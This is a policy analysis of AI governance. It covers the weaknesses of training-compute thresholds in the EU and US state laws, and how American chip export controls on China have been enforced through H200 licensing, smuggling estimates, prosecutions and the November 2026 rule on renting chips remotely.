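On this assumption, the compute needed to match a model above the American threshold in 2023 fell below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in late 2025. A developer could therefore match such a model while staying well below the EU threshold.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. That would bring the figure down to about 1.2 × 10^24. Ho and colleagues' own margin of error covers an even wider range, with halving times from 5 to 14 months:

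| Assumed rate | Gain per year | FLOP needed in December 2026 to match 10^26 in October 2023 | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8× | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8× | 3.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Threefold a year | 3× | 3.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Fourfold a year | 4× | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3× | 5.2 × 10^23 | No |

The highest result is about 30 times the lowest, and at the slowest rate the model would still be above the EU threshold. The rates also depend on the measure of performance and the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attributed most of the gain they could explain to a change in model design that helps large models more than small ones. They concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed. Extending any of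 these rates to 2026 also assumes that the rate continued.

DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months earlier, yet V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. A sixfold reduction in compute over 21 months is about 2.8-fold a year, and the real gain was probably larger because V3 was the better model. One pair of models cannot establish a rate, but V3 shows that a model can outperform the original GPT-4 on many tests with too little training compute to trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

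Heim and Koessler answer that better algorithms are gradual progress, not a way of cheating the threshold, and that regulators can lower the threshold. They add that it may not need to fall as fast as efficiency rises, because society may also get better at coping with a given capability. That is possible, but someone has to build defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases, whereas efficiency improves without any help from regulators.

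### Compute that the threshold does not count

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run by fine-tuning it, letting it use tools, or having it reason at length before it answers, which takes more compute per use. Hooker cites an estimate, as do Heim and Koessler, that such techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26.

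Heim and Koessler reply that larger models benefit from the same techniques, sometimes more, so the models trained with the most compute should remain the most capable. They suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin. The margin is useful, but which models are most capable matters less if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability.

Training compute became a less reliable way to rank models by capability in 2025. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* had defended thresholds because leading language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". Epoch AI then judged that GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was six months older and generally less capable. It attributed this to OpenAI getting more for its money from extra training of a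 smaller model after the main run. Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute again. OpenAI has not published the compute figure for either model, so outsiders cannot be sure which of the two passed 10^26.

GPT-5 also weakens Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation that regulators count only the main training run. They reasoned that fine-tuning added little compute and that developers repeated it often. The EU and the states count later training too, which now looks like the better choice, although this still leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions.

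Distillation is a way around the threshold that a developer could choose deliberately. It trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* warns that a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher while staying below 10^25 FLOP. The EU Act's preamble says that the total should include compute spent on generating synthetic data, but this adds little. Suppose a teacher the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model writes one trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters trains on them:

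- Generating the text takes about 2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Training the student takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

The total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The teacher model would have to generate about 12 trillion tokens for the total to reach that threshold.

As Fenwick also notes, the EU's better safeguard is its power to classify a model by other indicators, such as its performance on tests. The American state laws have no equivalent. An earlier version of New York's bill covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the amended definition omits them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues for closing such gaps and keeping the threshold, because no other measure identifies potentially dangerous models as easily.

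### What counts as an operation

Hooker also argues that the laws leave FLOP poorly defined, especially for mixture-of-experts models. The figure of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP given earlier for Trinity Large counts only its active parameters. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. The lower figure better fits the ordinary meaning of the laws, because they refer to the computation used in training, and inactive parameters perform none. Explicit guidance would still be useful, because the two figures differ by a factor of about 30.

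Training-compute thresholds apply less clearly to products that combine several models. Each model could be below the threshold even if the combination is more capable than any of them, and a law written for single models does not specify whether to add up their training compute.

Separate thresholds for particular fields have their own problems. Biden's order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, and Hooker points out that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. At least one biology model exceeded that threshold about sixfold without appearing much riskier than its predecessors. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds made sense for biology models, because researchers knew little about how the risk from these models grows with compute.

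### Whether to raise or lower the thresholds

Hooker complains that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler partly justify the figures by noting that in mid-2024 the lower one covered the leading models and the higher one would have covered only models trained with more compute than any then known. Neither figure can match that description for long if the compute used to train leading models grows fourfold a year.

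Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, since developers can reach the same capability with less compute. But cheaper chips and larger budgets bring more developers above any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10^26, and regulators might not have the staff to examine that many.

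Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. On the projection above, that would cut the caseload roughly in half by 2028, but it would also exempt some very capable models. If efficiency has improved threefold a year, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would be as capable as one trained with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in October 2023.

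One alternative is "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for improvements in algorithms. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers disagree on how to measure those improvements and a developer might have to reveal its methods to prove its figure.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index. The AI company Cohere, whose research lab she led, made a similar case for thresholds that change over time in its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds*. A percentile would keep the number of models regulators examine manageable. But a developer could not know before training whether its model would fall within the top few per cent, and regulators would examine the same share of models even in a year when many more were dangerous.

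Some proposals for international treaties would lower the compute limit on a schedule. The EU and California have kept fixed thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold to reflect better algorithms, while California's reviewers can only recommend a change to the legislature.

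## Enforcing the chip export controls: sales policy, smuggling and staffing

The American chip export controls were still in force in December 2026, but they kept fewer chips out of China than a reader of the rules would expect. The US government had approved the sale to China of about 880,000 chips that were far faster than the original limit allowed. Smugglers had probably brought in several hundred thousand more, and BIS had few people to stop them. For much of 2026, the Chinese government was the main obstacle to legal sales.

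### The H20 and the H200

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rule. Those chips had the combined speed of about 220,000 H100s. In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped the trade. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip, so sales did not resume.

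President Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US received 25% of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would deny licences for chips of this class. As Mondaq (2026) explains, it now decides case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

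- the total processing performance it ships to China and Macau is less than half of what it ships to American customers for use at home;
- the sales will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need;
- an independent laboratory in the US will check the chips' specifications before export;
- no prohibited party will get remote access to the chips.

The exporter must also submit the buyer's procedures for screening customers and name any remote users in eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS has few ways to check this information once the chips are in a Chinese data centre.

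The 25% payment became a tariff on imports into the US, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tariff applies to chips sold to China because they are made in Taiwan and have to pass through the US for testing. It covers two narrow bands of performance. One runs from a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits the H200, and the other fits the MI325X. Chips for American data centres are exempt.

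Many in Congress disliked the new policy. A week after the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to adversaries. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that the bill also included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. The bill had not become law as of December 2026.

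### How many H200s reached China

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese buyers, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) takes these figures from a November disclosure by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The approved total is more than 17 times the ordinary allowance that Biden's abandoned Diffusion Rule would have given a country like India or Poland. Alibaba's share was 75,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days at the useful speed assumed earlier.

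Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* also lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military ties, and together received 31% of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former American official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The January rule was supposed to keep such cases under close scrutiny, though being on the list does not prove that a company would use the chips for military work.

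Few of the approved chips reached China in the first half of 2026. In February, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 14 July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, described exports so far as "minimal". He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

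In August, Beijing began allowing some H200 chips into China, licensing imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's US-approved allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of the H200 and related licensed chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites Reuters as reporting that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

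The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI's data imply a price of roughly $25,000 for an H100 bought through normal channels. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Kessler's testimony also rules out a large stock in Hong Kong before mid-July. Either the figure is too high or it includes chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sales. The number in use on the mainland was more likely in the tens of thousands.

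### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so every estimate extrapolates from news reports and court cases. The first serious attempt came in October 2023, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried (CNAS, 2023).

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, revised their own forecast upward to a central estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their model treats small-scale resale through shell companies separately from bulk purchases by cloud companies that act as fronts, and samples thousands of random combinations of plausible order sizes and numbers of smugglers. At the central estimate, smuggled chips supplied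 about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied around 100,000 H100s, a figure they call "likely unreliable". Sellers can easily exaggerate their stock, and several may list the same chips.

Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026. It calculates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reaches this figure from two directions:

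- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Epoch AI added up the chips in public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure for claims that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all diversion. The central result was 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** It multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by what each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000 chips), and added an allowance for buyers who bypassed the market. The central result was 700,000.

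The first calculation depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch AI took partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. Little evidence from chip smuggling supports either range.

Two cases also make up 89% of the total on the list of allegations. The charges against men linked to the server maker Super Micro account for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and chips apparently missing from the cloud company Megaspeed account for about 111,000. Megaspeed's chips may turn out to be somewhere legal, and without them the total would fall to about 171,000. Epoch AI's model therefore allows Megaspeed's contribution to be as low as zero.

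| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three results support each other less than they would if they were independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took part of its market model from CNAS. They also rely on many of the same news reports. An estimate of at least 100,000 smuggled chips a year seems well supported for 2024 and 2025, but anything more precise depends on guesses about undetected smuggling.

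BIS approved more chips in six months than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in two years. If Beijing had let in all the approved chips, American licensing would have added more to China's supply than smuggling did.

### The prosecutions

American prosecutors brought a series of cases starting in August 2025. In the first, they charged two Chinese nationals in California with sending controlled Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, the alleged exports ran from October 2022, the month the controls began, to July 2025. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee lists further cases from November and December 2025, including one against what the Justice Department called a major smuggling network.

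In the largest case, in March 2026, prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China. According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, a front company bought servers worth $2.5 billion, but the indictment specifically alleges only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. On 1 October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, in a case involving more than $300 million of servers.

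Most of these remain allegations. In the case against Hao Global, a plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China, a tiny fraction of any of the estimates. A conviction does not recover the chips, and *5G CATS* also points out that investigators reconstructed the shipments from business records months or years later.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became a large buyer of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI quotes reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The 50,000 "missing" chips in the smuggling estimates are the difference between these two figures.

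The government was slow to act against Megaspeed. Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the following month. BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had cut it off and less than a week after the Commerce and Justice departments announced a joint criminal investigation.

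BIS listed Megaspeed because of a "significant risk" of diversion, but did not find that any diversion had happened (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Suppliers now need a licence to send it any item subject to American export law, and BIS will normally refuse.

McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect because BIS had left out a provision that extends such listings to goods made abroad, which include most of Nvidia's chips. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, another rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made. That looks like the better reading, and it leaves a gap only for less powerful chips.

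Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified about the case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to server makers who sold to others. He did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them.

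Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia's general counsel had cut Megaspeed off after some inspections were blocked. Senators of both parties doubted his account, partly because he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

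Nvidia's delay in cutting off Megaspeed is harder to defend. Huang testified that he learned of the federal investigation "sometime in 2024", according to the L.A. Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). Nvidia therefore waited at least five months before it stopped selling to the company.

American law gives companies little reason to act faster. Grunewald and Fist explain that an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know about the diversion, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. A company that looks closely at its customers may therefore take on more legal risk than one that doesn't. The main dispute now is over what Nvidia knew. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company.

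### BIS's budget and staff

Congress's budget for the 2026 fiscal year gave BIS at least $10 million specifically to enforce the limits on who may use advanced chips and for what. That is about 0.4% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. The White House had asked for $313 million for the whole bureau, up from $191 million the year before. CNAS estimated that BIS spent about $55 million a year on enforcement, less than half of what smugglers probably earned from three of the cases reported in the press.

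In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Also in 2025, the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, wrote that only one of them covered Southeast Asia, through which most of the alleged shipments passed. BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its own staff in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit what BIS officers can investigate inside China.

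More officers would help, but access may be a bigger constraint. Suppose that 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 processors really had gone. An inspector who had a full list, chose chips at random and insisted on seeing each one would need only seven checks for a 96% chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − (86,000 / 136,000)^7 ≈ 0.96

One officer could do that in a single visit, but BIS had no right to enter the building and no chip registry like the one Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023. As a cheap first step, they now suggest requiring companies to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands.

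They also recommended paying informants. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which passed the Senate in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. On a fine of $200 million, which Grunewald and Fist think several of the 2024 cases could have produced, an informant would receive $20 million to $60 million. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to set up a secure reporting site within 120 days and open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill would also bar employers from punishing staff who came forward.

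The bill is modelled on a whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which has paid out over $2.2 billion since 2011. This approach suits chip smuggling well, because employees of server makers and cloud companies can see things that six officers cannot. It would do less against schemes run entirely by people outside the US, where BIS may never be able to collect a fine. The House does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

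### Nvidia's case against the controls

Nvidia long maintained that smuggling was a minor problem. In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taipei there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. After the Super Micro charges, two senators asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether his remarks had misled officials into granting licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

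In his December 2026 testimony, he abandoned the claim that there was no evidence of smuggling. The narrower claim that the proven cases are small is true, but that reflects the difficulty of proof more than the amount of smuggling, because prosecutors need records from several countries and nobody can inspect the chips where they end up.

Nvidia's commercial argument is stronger. Huang says that American companies should be free to sell older generations of chips abroad, because a ban leaves the Chinese market to domestic competitors, above all Huawei, which could use the revenue to improve its own chips. Kessler defended the January rule on similar grounds, saying that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

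The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* sets out the counterargument that China restricts foreign companies as its own improve, so American sales may only fill a gap until Chinese chips are ready. Beijing's behaviour supports that view. A government content to depend on Nvidia would not have restricted the H20 after the US allowed its export again, then held back the H200 for months. Nvidia can answer that the controls are why Beijing does not want to rely on American suppliers. That may be right, but then the damage is largely done, and lifting the controls now would not win back much of the market.

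### Whether the controls have limited Chinese AI

The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without stopping its best developers from training strong models. Chinese companies wanted 3.4 million H200-class chips in six months, and other buyers paid a premium for smuggled chips, 28% and 106% above the original price in the two orders for which Epoch AI gives both figures. Domestic chips were a poor substitute, at least until recently. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

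Epoch AI's figures also imply that China, smuggled chips included, had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The controls were only one reason, as American companies were spending enormous sums on data centres and Beijing turned some chips away. The figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

DeepSeek, the usual counterexample, trained a model that rivalled leading American ones using H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed. Its success is therefore mostly evidence that BIS set the first threshold badly. Nvidia also gave DeepSeek technical help in using those chips efficiently, according to a congressman's letter described in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

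Prices and delivery times are better evidence that the controls leaked. Grunewald and Fist report that in 2024 smuggled chips did not cost much more in China than legal ones did in the US, and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. Even the 106% premium in Epoch AI's data would make chips expensive for a well-funded company rather than unobtainable. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 had been smuggled in, with a range from about a fifth to more than half.

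## Rented chips abroad and the American rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could gain access to chips it could not lawfully buy by smuggling them or by renting them in a third country. Most of the industry thought renting was legal until November 2026, when BIS issued a rule restricting it.

### How renting got around the controls

In January 2009, BIS advised that a company selling computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything. BIS repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The advice mattered little while anyone could buy the chips. Once the controls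 of October 2022 stopped sales to China, the advice left an obvious way around them, because a developer can train a model on rented chips.

Demand then moved to China's neighbours. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, a much higher rank than the size of their economies would suggest. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

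Chinese customers account for only part of that boom. Malaysia's second finance minister says Western companies run most of the country's largest data centres and use them mainly for their own needs (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*).

The Institute for Progress forecasts that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The forecast is hard to check because nobody keeps a register of rented chips.

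After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it was unclear whether even a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips outright. About a year later, the Commerce Department announced that it would enforce that requirement. But according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the department did not tell data centres to stop using chips they already had.

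### What the new rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after its release, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

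The main provision concerns data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send them advanced AI chips, or servers containing such chips, if both of these are true:

- The data centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts if either its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's is in one of those places.
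- The supplier has "knowledge" of this, which in export law includes being aware of a high probability.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials will decide each license application case by case, which is more lenient than the treatment of most direct sales. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS still presumes it will refuse to license the most powerful chips for China, so a Chinese company has a better chance of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia than of buying one at home.

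Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster across buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as a single system, even if the link is only digital. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies would together exceed the threshold.

Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a Singaporean start-up rents the chips to train a model for Alibaba, BIS counts the capacity as provided for Alibaba.

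The requirement also applies after delivery. A data centre in Thailand might import chips for local customers and later rent them to a Chinese company. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, so the data centre's owner or operator would need a licence, even if it had no part in the original import. Suppliers that deliver chips without a licence have to warn the recipient of this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

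The supplier has to collect evidence of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. This changes suppliers' incentives a lot, because ignorance is now much less useful as a defence.

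Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant" here, though A&O Shearman thinks it is reasonable to assume the 12 million threshold applies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is also unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

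The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS argues that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The chips must do nothing else for the listed companies, and the supplier must report the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

This exemption could be very useful to a company like ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations. It is also hard to police, because the chips that rank videos during the day could train a language model at night, and the supplier's report would not show it.

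### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold of 12 million. According to the National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of the newer B300s would also exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

At the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, a cluster of 757 H100s delivers about 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second. The time it would need for a run of 10^25 FLOP is:

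10^25 / (757 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 382 days

The same cluster would take very different lengths of time for other runs:

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| EU threshold for presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | About a year |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | About 2 years |
| Largest Llama 3 model | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 4 years |
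| American state thresholds | 10^26 | About 10 and a half years |

A company that stayed below the threshold could therefore train something like DeepSeek-V3 in a few months, but could not keep up with developers whose runs are many times larger. These estimates exclude the experiments before the final run. The threshold is also low in terms of power. Based on the power figures used earlier, 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt before cooling, while BIS's May 2025 advice alerted exporters to data centres above 10 megawatts.

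A customer could still stay under the threshold by spreading its orders across providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, or 7,000 in total, without any data centre exceeding it. On the rule's wording, the sites would not count as linked. The company could not easily combine the chips for one large training run, which needs fast connections, but they would work well for serving a finished model to users or running many separate experiments. Egan and Heim described this "structuring" problem in 2023.

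### Licences by country and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule

BIS also requires licences for shipments to certain countries, regardless of who uses the chips there. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. When reviewing an application, BIS will consider how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well that country cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

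The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement, based on a July 2026 rule that gave it favourable treatment. The November rule requires a licence for chips going there unless every company in the transaction is preapproved.

| Destination | Who is exempt | How BIS decides |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign data centres above the 12 million TPP threshold | Commercial recommender systems, if the supplier reports them | Case by case |
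| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, if the supplier reports monthly | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Transactions involving only preapproved companies | Presumption of approval |

Under the exemption for American companies, Microsoft could bring chips into Malaysia without a country licence, but WilmerHale points out that the data-centre provision has no exception for American operators. Microsoft's supplier would still need a licence if the site was going to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The monthly reports must give the buyer, its ultimate parent, the destination, the product, the quantity and the TPP. For these shipments, the reports amount to a modest version of the notification system that Grunewald and Fist proposed in 2025.

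BIS also partly closed a third route, in which a Chinese company designs its own chip and has a foreign factory make it. Factories now have fewer ways to show that such a chip falls outside the controls. The change also affects some designers with no connection to China. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those in Israel that BIS has not already approved.

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country groups, its special status for trusted data centres and its controls on model weights. BIS kept its worldwide authority over foreign-made servers that contain controlled chips. Without that authority, a manufacturer in Taiwan could avoid the new rule by assembling the server there.

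### The words "for an entity"

The October 2023 revision already required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. BIS now argues that these words always covered indirect arrangements in which a Chinese company either buys the chips, perhaps through someone else, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre. BIS defines such a user as one that uses more than half of the computing power.

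This older control and the new threshold can cover different data centres. If a data centre rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the rented chips total less than 12 million TPP but make up more than 50% of its capacity, so it would fall under only the 2023 rule as BIS reads it. A data centre that rents out 2,000 of its 10,000 H100s would fall under only the new provision.

BIS advises companies that violated the 2023 requirement to report themselves, which could be expensive for suppliers that relied on the earlier advice. The National Law Review describes BIS as applying the prohibition retroactively, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

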